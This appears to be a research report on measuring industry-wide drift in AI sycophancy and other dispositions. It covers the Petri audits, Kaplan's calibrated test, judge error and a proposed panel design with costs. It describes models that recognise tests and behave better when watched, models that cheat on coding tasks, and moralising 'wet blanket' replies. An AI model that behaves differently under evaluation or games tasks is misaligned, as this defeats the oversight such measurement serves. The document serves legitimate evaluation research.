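Anthropic wrote Petri, and Claude models have ranked at or near the top of every published round. Petri's seeds and dimensions may therefore reflect what Anthropic already trains its models to do.

Some evidence counts against crude favouritism towards Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 3 had one of the two worst sycophancy scores in the first round, and anyone can inspect the code and rerun the test. Anthropic no longer controls Petri, and says it gave the tool to Meridian so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. Outside organisations ran the June comparison.

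Moving Petri to a nonprofit does not remove the advantage Anthropic may have from using it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A company that uses the same test for a year can improve its models' scores faster than the behaviour the test is meant to measure, even without meaning to. Other developers can do the same, since the seeds are public. A panel could guard against this by keeping some seeds private and having people who don't work for the developers write them. If Claude's lead were smaller on the private seeds, part of its lead on the public ones probably came from familiarity with them.

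### When a model recognises the test

Many models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested made its good results harder to interpret. The version 2.0 changes cut such remarks by a median of 47.3% in Claude models. This figure does not measure how much less often the models recognised the test, since a model can notice without mentioning it.

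Later work suggests that the difference matters. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude models to distinguish real usage data from synthetic copies. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time and Opus 4.7 was right 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Yet in one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test (Anthropic published both results).

More frequent test recognition in newer models could create a false trend. Suppose every generation flatters users in 20% of ordinary conversations but only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If the share of tests recognised rises from 20% to 60%, measured flattery falls from 17% (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) to 11% (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5), even though flattery in ordinary conversations stays at 20%.

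How often this happens with sycophancy is unknown. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of its transcripts that passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated on coding tasks about as often as before. So a more realistic test may not change the result, at least for that behaviour. But about two-thirds of the transcripts still didn't pass, so the models may have recognised the improved test too.

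Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on to Petri that tests an agent inside the software it normally runs in. A panel that adopted Dish halfway through would have to run the old and new set-ups side by side for at least one model generation, or the effect of the extra realism could look like drift.

### Why developers' own rates cannot fill the gap

Developers also publish their own sycophancy figures, but these measure different things from each other and from Petri, so readers can't use the numbers to rank the companies. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 is a share of replies to prompts written to provoke sycophancy, and Anthropic's is a share of real conversations in which people asked for guidance. A Petri score is an average severity over scenarios that are mostly not about sycophancy.

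Each figure can still be useful within one company if the test stays the same. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but had a reservation about "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise too much. This reservation matters for measuring drift because a model can score better on flattery by becoming needlessly negative. The judge in Anthropic's audits is also usually another Claude model, as it was for Mythos 5, and scores from another company's judge might show a smaller improvement.

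Developers could make their figures more comparable without revealing their private tests. If each scored the same public set of anchor transcripts with its own judge and rubric, outsiders could see how strict each developer's scale was and whether it had changed since the last release.

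## How small a change can be detected: Kaplan's calibrated test

Rescoring stored conversations shows whether a grader has changed, but a measured change in a model can still be due to chance. Kaplan calculates that reliably detecting a rise in a model's rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Kaplan also argues that most published rates of this kind are too imprecise to show a change in a single model.

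Kaplan's remedy is to calibrate a behavioural test the way a laboratory calibrates a scale. Before using a scale, a laboratory checks that it gives the same reading for the same object, tests it with known weights and states the smallest difference it can detect. The study takes the equivalent three steps with its behavioural test on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Questions, paraphrases and pairs

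The test's basic unit is a stem, a question written to reveal one disposition. A separate AI model rewrote each stem in six ways, and the tested models answered every wording twice. One set of 30 stems covers self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't need), and another 30 cover acceptance of human oversight. A third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. An AI classifier decided which replies were "aligned", such as those that declined the extra resources. Drift is the percentage-point difference between two model versions' shares of aligned replies.

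Thirty stems produce 360 replies, but those replies are not independent, because a model that fails on a question in one wording tends to fail on it in the others. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 360 replies could provide only as much information as 120 independent ones. Kaplan therefore estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling whole stems rather than single replies. Under this method, a study that asks the same eight questions thousands of times still has a sample of only eight stems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups on one reading test made the standard error three times too small.

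Kaplan also compared the two versions' answers to the same wording. If scores have variance σ² in both versions and correlate at ρ, the average difference over n independent questions has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

A correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores halves the variance of the difference between them, which is as good as doubling the number of questions. This gain requires no extra questions, but both versions must answer the same ones.

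### A reading of zero and a known dose

In the null test, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, whatever the classifier's biases, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

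Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used a second null test to check the software. The test ran the model with a speed-up method that, in theory, leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so a difference would point to a bug. It exposed two defects during development.

A null test on samples taken in one session cannot reveal differences between sessions, and Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A classifier that labelled replies at random would also pass the test, since it would find no difference between any two models.

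Kaplan's medical-advice experiment addresses this second problem by using known doses of bad answers. Every copy of a model trained on the same 6,000 questions, and only the share of bad answers varied. The copies were compared with the one trained entirely on good answers, rather than with the original model, because fine-tuning can change a model whatever the training data contains. The Llama copy trained on good answers refused harmful requests 19 percentage points less often than the original Llama.

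Training Qwen entirely on bad answers lowered its aligned rate on self-interest by 12 points, so the test responds to a real change. In a preliminary run, the same training lowered self-interest by about 18 points, but the average over seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, so a single overall score would have missed the change.

A sycophancy test could be checked in the same way. The warm copies that Ibrahim and colleagues trained would be a suitable dose, since their experiment showed that these copies agree with false beliefs more often.

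### The smallest change the test can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. A true change of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. If the true change is 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance rises to 80%.

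The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many stems. If a drift of 3.2 points can be detected with 30 stems, detecting a drift of 1.6 points requires 120 stems. The table gives the range of Kaplan's results, in percentage points.

| Model and setting | Aligned rate on self-interest | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
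|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | About 95% | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | About 85% | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | About 63% | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

The test is most precise for a model near the top of the scale because that model's answers vary least. A yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.05 at 95% and 0.23 at 63%. Detecting a 5-point drift in self-interest would take about 50 to 140 stems for Llama or for Qwen with reasoning off. But a model at 95% can improve by only 5 points, so the test may not detect further progress.

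Adding new questions improves precision more efficiently than repeating existing ones. In an example from Miller, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, about 610 questions asked once each would also reach 7.5 points, with less than a third as many answers.

### What a finding of no drift rules out

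A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. For each null result, Kaplan therefore reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval.

Two of the Qwen results, neither of them significant, show why this matters. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% bad answers drifted by −1.2 points (interval −2.9 to +0.9). The bound is 2.9 points, so a drift of 5 points is unlikely. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 25% bad answers drifted by −4.7 points (interval −9.2 to +0.3). The bound is 9.2 points, so the true drift could be substantial.

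A bound is most useful when researchers decide in advance the largest change they would ignore. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference when planning the experiments but did not formally set this as a threshold before measuring. The earlier study of speed-up methods set its threshold in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

### How much of the noise comes from the judge

When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than making the classifier more consistent.

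Kaplan's low figure measures how often one judge disagrees with itself, so it applies only to a comparison that uses one judge throughout, and even then it does not show that the judge is right. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured a different quantity, how much three judges disagree with one another. In its analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and adding questions does not reduce this part.

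### Reasoning can hide a change

The copy of Qwen trained on 75% bad answers drifted by about 1 point on self-interest with reasoning on and by about 30 with it off. In a separate experiment, even a few sentences of reasoning (at most 256 tokens) reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mostly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the original safety training. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, which fits the first explanation, but that result is uncertain.

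Turning reasoning on or off also changes the answers of a model that nobody has retrained. The original Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest 95.6% of the time with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. This is a serious problem for comparing generations, because many older models answer immediately and many newer ones reason first.

Kaplan's figures show how misleading such a comparison could be. Let the copy trained on good answers, with reasoning off, stand in for an older model. It scores 87.8%. Let the copy trained on 75% bad answers, with reasoning on, stand in for its successor. It scores about 95.4%, an apparent improvement of 7.6 points. That figure combines two changes:

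+7.6 = −30.4 (change with reasoning off) + 38.0 (effect of turning reasoning on)

A study could report that the newer model had improved even though its direct answers had become much worse. Both results would be useful, because the overall improvement describes what people see if they use each model's default setting, while the decline in direct answers is closer to a like-for-like test of what training changed.

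Other studies suggest the effect is often much smaller in released models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that reasoning changed refusal rates by at most 1.5 points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests models as spiritual companions, reasoning barely changed three models' scores or their steadfastness under pressure. The direction can also vary. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen-3 models safer but the smallest and largest riskier.

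*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning generally made models' final answers less sycophantic, but sometimes produced a misleading justification for agreeing with the user. A shift towards reasoning models could therefore lower an industry sycophancy score even if answers given without reasoning stayed just as sycophantic. Only testing each model with and without reasoning would show how much of the fall came from the reasoning setting.

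Testing both ways is not always possible. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons and does not accept a fixed reasoning budget. Claude Opus 5's effort setting affects how often it reasons at all. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that Opus 5 reasoned in only 21.8% of replies at maximum effort in one English test.

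Turning reasoning off may not stop it completely either. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that, with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer on a mathematics test, compared with 11,000 with reasoning on. A study should therefore record the reasoning setting and, where the provider reveals it, whether the model reasoned before each reply.

### When a judge's errors cancel

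A judge's constant errors shrink a measured change but do not create one, so Kaplan argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it scores. Let p be the true share of sycophantic replies, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f stay constant, the measured change is (s − f) times the true change.

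The argument fails if the judge is more accurate on one generation than the other. Suppose 30% of replies are sycophantic in both generations and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the newer model flatters more subtly, so that the judge catches 70% of sycophantic replies instead of 90%, the measured rate falls from 30.5% to 24.5% even though sycophancy hasn't changed.

A small difference in the judge's accuracy between versions can reverse a result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), the true share of good answers rises by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge recognises good answers from the new version 3 points less often, the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Adding more questions would only make this false decline look more certain.

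Such reversals also happen in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were poor at telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones, so this is an extreme case.

Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Sweet Talkers* that errors in scoring sycophancy itself varied by model. On first replies to ordinary requests for relationship advice, the researchers' own scores for indirectness were 41 to 56 points higher than an AI judge's for GPT-5 Mini, but only 12 to 17 points higher for Gemini 3 Flash. If the judge's errors differed this much between two successive models, they could create a false change of 28 to 44 points. These two models come from different companies, however, so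 the study does not show how often such differences arise between generations.

Changes in style are a likely cause, because length, format and tone can all affect a judge's verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that seven judges were good at ignoring irrelevant changes but much worse at responding to relevant ones. A judge's errors can also shift as the models it rates become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underrate that of stronger ones. A fixed judge might therefore overrate one generation and underrate the next, at least on factual questions.

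Some biases cancel out when the models being compared come from one developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. If that advantage stays constant, it distorts the ranking of developers but not the change from one Claude model to the next.

The assumption of constant errors is more plausible in Kaplan's experiment than in an industry comparison, because Kaplan compared copies of one model trained on the same questions. But it did not always hold even there, because the classifier did poorly on replies based on a misreading of the question. With reasoning off, the Qwen copy trained on good answers scored 5 points higher than the original when those replies were included. When they were excluded, the gain fell to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

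The null test cannot reveal this problem because both of its samples come from the same model. People need to label a sample of replies from each generation, so that researchers can estimate s and f separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example of subtle flattery, the correction gives (30.5 − 5) / 85 = 30% for the older model and (24.5 − 5) / 65 = 30% for the newer one, so the false improvement disappears. Using one model's error rates to correct both can increase the error. When Fiedler did this, the 12.7-point error in direction grew to 33 points. The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close, and the only real solution then is a better judge.

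### What the study leaves untested

Kaplan tested two small open models and changed them deliberately. The study did not include closed models or developers' ordinary updates, so the 30-point gap between reasoning settings may not apply to larger commercial models.

The main experiments also did not test warmth or sycophancy. The preliminary run checked whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, but it used only about 25 question wordings per disposition, enough to detect only a large shift. The formula for minimum detectable drift would work for a sycophancy test, but the 3-point figure would not apply. Researchers would have to measure the standard error again with their own questions, models and judge.

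Kaplan, the study's only author, reviewed every stem alone, including which answer should count as aligned. The code and the scores for each reply are public, so other researchers can check the calculations. A stronger test would be for a second team to repeat the study with its own stems, which would show whether the results depend on one person's choice of questions.

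## Designing a panel that could show an industry trend

No existing study has everything a panel would need, so a panel is most likely to work if it combines features of several. The table compares eight of these studies.

| Study | Models | Timing | How answers are scored | What it measures | Evidence on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and Zou | 20, from eight developers | One round, trend by release date | As in each original paper | 50 published effects | Reproduction checks |
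| Findeis and colleagues | 10, from three developers | One round, several generations | An AI grader, repeated with a second | 40 traits, relative to GPT-4o | The graders disagreed on confidence |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 | One analysis of existing agent runs | Word counts and AI labels | Six factors, named afterwards | Stability test for each feature |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 | One round | Fixed answer options | Personality and risk-taking | Response bias explained 81–90% of personality differences |
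| Huang and Zhang | 11, from three developers | One round | Count of changed verdicts | Giving way when challenged | Two wordings differed by 20 points for one model |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2, from one developer | API tests two months apart | Two people and an AI grader | Eight harmful or helpful behaviours | Standard errors |
| Petri | 14 in the first round | Several rounds | AI judges that changed between rounds | Up to 38 dimensions | No common scale between rounds |
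| Kaplan | 2 open-weight models | Before and after deliberate changes | Two AI scorers, one using labels and one a seven-point scale | Share of "aligned" replies | Detects drifts of 2.5 to 10.8 points on self-interest |

The studies that covered many developers measured them only once, and those that measured repeatedly either covered one developer or changed their judges. The studies are weakest on precision. Kaplan notes that none of five earlier studies of behavioural change, including that of Kirgis and colleagues, reports the resolution of its measurement.

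A panel could test every developer's models with the same questions, as Queen and Zou did, and publish each developer's scores, as Zhao and colleagues did. It could add Huang and Zhang's control conversations without a challenge, Kirgis and colleagues' comparison of app and API, and Kaplan's null test. Its designers should define each trait before testing and score caving, praise and unprompted objections separately.

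### Which developers to follow

A fixed panel follows the same developers and tests each new flagship model they release. Each change can then be traced to a particular developer, but the panel gradually becomes less representative of the industry as new developers attract users.

It makes more sense to rotate the questions than the developers in the panel. Household surveys often use a rotating panel, which replaces some members on a schedule, to spare people from answering for years. AI models don't need that relief, and because there are few large developers, each departure would cut short a series that took years to build.

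A repeated cross-section tests whichever models are popular at the time, so it describes current use, but its membership can change very quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers requests that businesses' applications send to models through Vercel's service. It reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) rose from under 1% in April 2026 to 22.6% in June. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the service have a half-life of six weeks, which would leave only about 22% of traffic with the same models after three months.

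The best compromise is a fixed panel with a rule for admitting newcomers. For example, a developer could join once its products pass a set level of use in two consecutive rounds, and stay for as long as it releases models. Dropping developers when they become unpopular would bias the results if popularity depends on the trait being measured. A small cross-section of the industry, measured alongside the panel, could show what the panel misses.

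### How entry and exit create a trend

In this invented example, no developer ever changes, but each round the least sycophantic one closes and a newcomer arrives that is more sycophantic than all the others.

| Round | Developers' sycophancy scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 35 |
| 2 | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 45 |
| 3 | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 55 |

The average rises by 10 points a round, but the change is zero among developers present in both consecutive rounds. A panel should publish the change among these continuing developers as its measure of drift and report the 10-point rise as the effect of developers joining and leaving.

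AI prices show that the gap can be large. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the prices of continuing models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while prices at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. Almost all of the difference came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. In the three months when the index moved most, continuing listings contributed very little to the change.

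The same choice of what to follow over time arises for dispositions. A dated model version should keep behaving the same way, so a panel that followed individual versions would find almost no drift, however much each release differed from the last. The panel therefore has to follow each developer across successive releases.

### A common slope and each developer's own

Adding a slope for each developer to the earlier trend formula separates a shared trend from what each company does:

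score = developer level + common slope × time + developer's own slope × time + error

The developer level is each developer's baseline. The common slope is the yearly change that all developers share, and a developer's own slope is how much that developer's yearly change differs from the shared one. Time is the model's release date. The error includes chance variation in the answers and the grading.

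An easy way to estimate the common slope is to fit a line through each developer's releases and average the slopes. Suppose six developers change by +4, +1, −2, +5, 0 and −1 points a year. The mean is 7 / 6, or about 1.2, and the standard deviation is 2.8, so

standard error = 2.8 / √6 ≈ 1.14

95% interval = 1.2 ± 2.57 × 1.14 ≈ −1.8 to 4.1

The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six slopes give only a rough estimate of how much developers vary. The interval includes zero, so the panel has not shown a common trend.

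More prompts would not help. The uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the mean slope = (variance between developers' true slopes + error variance of each slope) / number of developers

Adding prompts reduces only the error variance. Even if the six slopes in the example were exact, the interval would still run from −1.8 to 4.1, because the developers' models really did move in different directions. If the slopes had been +1, +1, +2, +1, +1 and +1, the mean would be the same but the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.6, which would be good evidence of a common trend.

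If these six developers are the whole industry, the average rose by 1.2 points, and describing that past change requires no interval. The interval is needed to judge whether something is pushing developers in general, so that a seventh company would probably move the same way. Even if every figure were exact, this would not be industry-wide drift, because only three of the six rose.

With developers this varied, a panel of six has an 80% chance of detecting a common slope of about 4 points a year, and a panel of twelve has the same chance of detecting a slope of about 2.5 points. Both figures assume that developers move independently. Copying or shared rating suppliers would make the real precision worse.

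A straight line would also mostly miss reversals like that of OpenAI's chat models, which went from friendlier than GPT-4o to less friendly and back again over three releases. The panel should therefore plot every release as well as the fitted line. It should leave gaps where a model is missing, as Zhu did with missing prices, instead of filling them with estimates.

### Weighting by users

Suppose the first of the six developers has half of all users and the others have a tenth each. The user-weighted mean is

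0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × (1 − 2 + 5 + 0 − 1) = 2.3 points a year

The user-weighted mean estimates how the average user's experience changed. It is nearly twice the unweighted mean, but most of it comes from one company, so it isn't stronger evidence of a common trend. If the third developer had half of the users instead, the weighted mean would be −0.1.

The panel's market-share weights are uncertain. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates of web visits from the data company Similarweb. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to seven leading chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. These figures leave out Meta AI inside Meta's apps and major Chinese assistants such as Doubao. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis based on Similarweb data, notes that web traffic also misses AI built into other software.

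Market shares differ between phone apps and the web. Fortune (2026) reported app shares of 45.3% for ChatGPT and 15.2% for Grok, xAI's chatbot, in early 2026. Their shares of web visits that January were 64.5% and 3.5%. If Grok alone became 10 points more sycophantic, the user-weighted average would rise by 1.5 points with the app weights and by less than 0.4 points with the web weights.

For business use, the result depends on whether the panel weights models by tokens or by spending. Anthropic received 61% of spending through Vercel's service in June 2026 but handled 32% of the tokens. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August but accounted for 14% of estimated spending.

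Weights also change over time. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 73.1% in October 2025 to 56.6% a year later. If ChatGPT had flattered users in 30% of replies and every other product had done so in 10%, the visit-weighted average would have fallen from 24.6% to 21.3% even though no model had changed. A panel should therefore publish one series with fixed weights, which shows changes in behaviour, and another with current weights, which also reflects people switching products.

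Some changes in the panel's weights don't reflect changes in use. Microsoft moved its Copilot chatbot to a new web address in autumn 2026. Counting only visits to the old address would have shown a 52% fall in October, although total visits to the two addresses were flat.

People also use different developers' products for different things. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites company figures in which more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, while computing and mathematics made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website. A full user-weighted average would therefore need weights for topics as well as developers. Until better data exist, the unweighted mean should be the main test of a common trend, reported alongside user-weighted averages calculated with at least two sets of weights.

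### Leaked questions

Public questions let outsiders check the results, but developers can train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Private questions reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because testers have to send them to the developer's servers to get an answer.

Leaked questions can distort a trend while leaving the ranking of models intact. Zhu's price index depends on ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones. Zhu could check nine of them for leakage, and six behaved differently for newer models in a way that fits leaked questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998). But under one standard treatment of measurement error, it cut the estimated yearly fall in log prices by 0.40, which is large next to the study's main estimate of 0.51. A drift panel could likewise rank developers correctly while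 getting the size of the change badly wrong.

The panel should use two sets of similar questions, one public and one private, and compare how scores change on each. If flattery falls by 8 points on the public questions and by 3 on the private ones, about 5 points of the public improvement probably came from familiarity with the questions.

The panel also needs to replace its private questions on a schedule. Every six months, it could retire and publish a quarter of them and add new ones. *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study on Robust and Fair Evaluation* (2025) suggests that this is practical. The study tested nearly 50 models between 2023 and 2025, usually within a week of release, and constantly updated a private question bank.

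### Linking old and new questions

New questions may provoke more flattery than the ones they replace, so scores from two sets aren't directly comparable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the usual remedy from educational testing, which is to repeat some questions in every test. These anchor questions make it possible to put scores from both sets on one scale. They are different from anchor transcripts, which are used to detect changes in the grader.

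Another way is to have the same models answer both sets. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used overlap of this kind to join 38 AI benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models do little to connect the scale.

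The same approach works for a disposition if C stands for a model's tendency to flatter and D for how strongly a set of questions discourages flattery. Suppose the current models flatter in 30% of answers to the old set and 42% of answers to the new one. Six months later, their successors flatter in 36% of answers to the new set. The rate on the new set has fallen from 42% to 36%, but comparing 36% with the 30% from the old set would make it look like a rise.

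The correction uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which reverse the S-shaped curve. With α equal to 1 for both sets:

effect of the new questions = ln(0.42 / 0.58) − ln(0.30 / 0.70) = 0.52

successors on the old scale = ln(0.36 / 0.64) − 0.52 = −1.10

A log-odds of −1.10 corresponds to 25%, so flattery actually fell from 30% to 25%.

Small errors build up when each question set is linked only to the one before it. If each link has a standard error of 0.5 points and the errors are independent, four links have a combined standard error of 0.5 × √4 = 1 point. A small core of private questions that the panel never replaces would connect the first and last rounds directly, as long as the questions don't leak. Open-weight models can help too, since researchers can rerun them on new questions long after developers have retired comparable closed models.

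Three further problems can undermine a link:

- **Range.** *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that anchor questions measure a model poorly if it falls outside the range of the models used to calibrate them. If new models almost never give way to a single objection, the panel needs harder questions, such as longer arguments.
- **Questions that favour one family.** Some questions give one developer's models an advantage over others with the same overall score. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. Its authors split the developers into two halves, used one half's answers to choose questions with little family bias, and scored the other half's models on those questions.
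- **More than one trait.** A single scale fits poorly if models differ in several ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their scale predicted on a coding benchmark, while several did worse on one that involved images. Caving and praise therefore need separate scales.

### Test conditions, languages and human answers

The panel should test a dated version of each model through the API with no system prompt. It should also test each developer's consumer app with default settings and a new account. If only the app score changes, the cause is probably the product around the model. The API test should run with reasoning both on and off where the developer allows it.

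An English-only panel would miss much of the world's use. In September 2026, the United States accounted for 19.5% of ChatGPT's web visits and 12.0% of Gemini's. The mix of products also varies by country. DeepSeek had 73.2% of visits to the seven chatbots in China, and Gemini narrowly led ChatGPT in Italy. Native speakers should write some of the questions, because a polite correction in one language may sound rude in another. For the same reason, a score of 30% in Japanese may not mean the same thing as 30% in Portuguese, so the panel should compare trends across languages rather than levels.

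People should answer the questions too. Without human answers, the panel could show that models had become more agreeable but not whether they now agreed more than a sensible adviser would. The people should have relevant knowledge and work without AI help, and the grader should see their answers mixed in with the models' answers. Human answers also make a better long-term reference point than an old model such as GPT-4o, which was sycophantic.

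### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose a method after seeing the results can find a trend in almost any direction. Zhu's estimates of the yearly fall in price ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 in logs, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error and which benchmarks the analysis included. Because Zhu chose the main method beforehand, readers know which estimate is the main one and can use the others to judge how much it depends on these choices.

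Researchers running a drift panel should publish their plan before the first round. The plan should specify which developers qualify, which model counts as a flagship, how each trait is scored, which test is used to determine whether there is a common trend, and the smallest drift that matters. It should also cover what happens if a judge fails its checks or a developer releases nothing that year.

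The panel will still need room for exploration. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven dispositions, and the main experiments focused on the two with the clearest shifts. Because chance may have contributed to those shifts, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two dispositions and reported only the results from those questions. If the panel shows an unexpected change, researchers could likewise treat it as a hypothesis and test it with new questions in the next round.

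### Size and cost

Suppose the panel covers twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi. It tests two models from each, the flagship and the most widely used cheaper model. The test has 150 questions for each of four traits, in four languages, with reasoning on and off, and it asks everything twice:

24 models × 600 questions × 4 languages × 2 settings × 2 repeats = 230,400 conversations

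The cost estimate covers one six-monthly round. It assumes $40 an hour for human work and Momentic's listed prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 3,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per conversation | $3,000 |
| AI grading | Three judges, each with 4,000 input and 300 output tokens per conversation | $3,800 |
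| Human checks of the graders | 200 replies per model, three people, 4 minutes each | $38,400 |
| New questions and translation | 150 questions, 3.5 hours each | $21,000 |
| Human answers to new questions | Five per question and language, 5 minutes each | $10,000 |
| App tests | 100 conversations per developer, 10 minutes each | $8,000 |
| Two full-time staff | $150,000 a year each | $150,000 |
| Total | | About $234,000 |

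This comes to about $470,000 a year. The first round would cost about $93,000 more, because it would include writing all 600 questions and collecting human answers to them. Flagship models may cost more than GPT-6.1 Terra, but even if token prices were five times as high, each round would cost only about $27,000 more.

Kaplan's results for Llama show roughly how small a drift a panel could detect. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable drift in self-interest was 8.3 to 10.8 points. The same formula gives 3.7 to 4.8 points with 150 questions, for one model and one trait. Sycophancy questions may be noisier, so a pilot should check this before the panel's size is set.

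Adding another developer would cost about $4,400 a round, excluding staff time. Doubling the number of repeats would cost about $6,800 and barely narrow the interval around the common slope. Any spare money should therefore go to adding developers first, although there may be too few independent developers to use it all.

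## What regulators could do with a drift index

A panel of this size costs about $470,000 a year, which is within a national regulator's budget, but no current rule requires one. Officials in the European Union, the United States and China have named several harms linked to sycophancy. They mostly let each company choose its own tests, so nobody can combine the results to measure an industry trend.

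### What current rules ask companies to measure

Only one of five prominent instruments names sycophancy, and it is a letter with no legal force of its own. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they used "sycophantic" for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the people who rate it. Outside testers can see only the model's replies, so they would still need a rubric to apply this definition.

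Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the coalition's main demands as safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, with commitments due by 16 January 2026. The letter's signatories also wanted monitoring to continue after release but did not prescribe a common test. They based their threat on existing state laws, such as those against selling defective products. Florida, one of the signatories, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 (MLex, 2026), but the MLex report does not link the suit to the letter.

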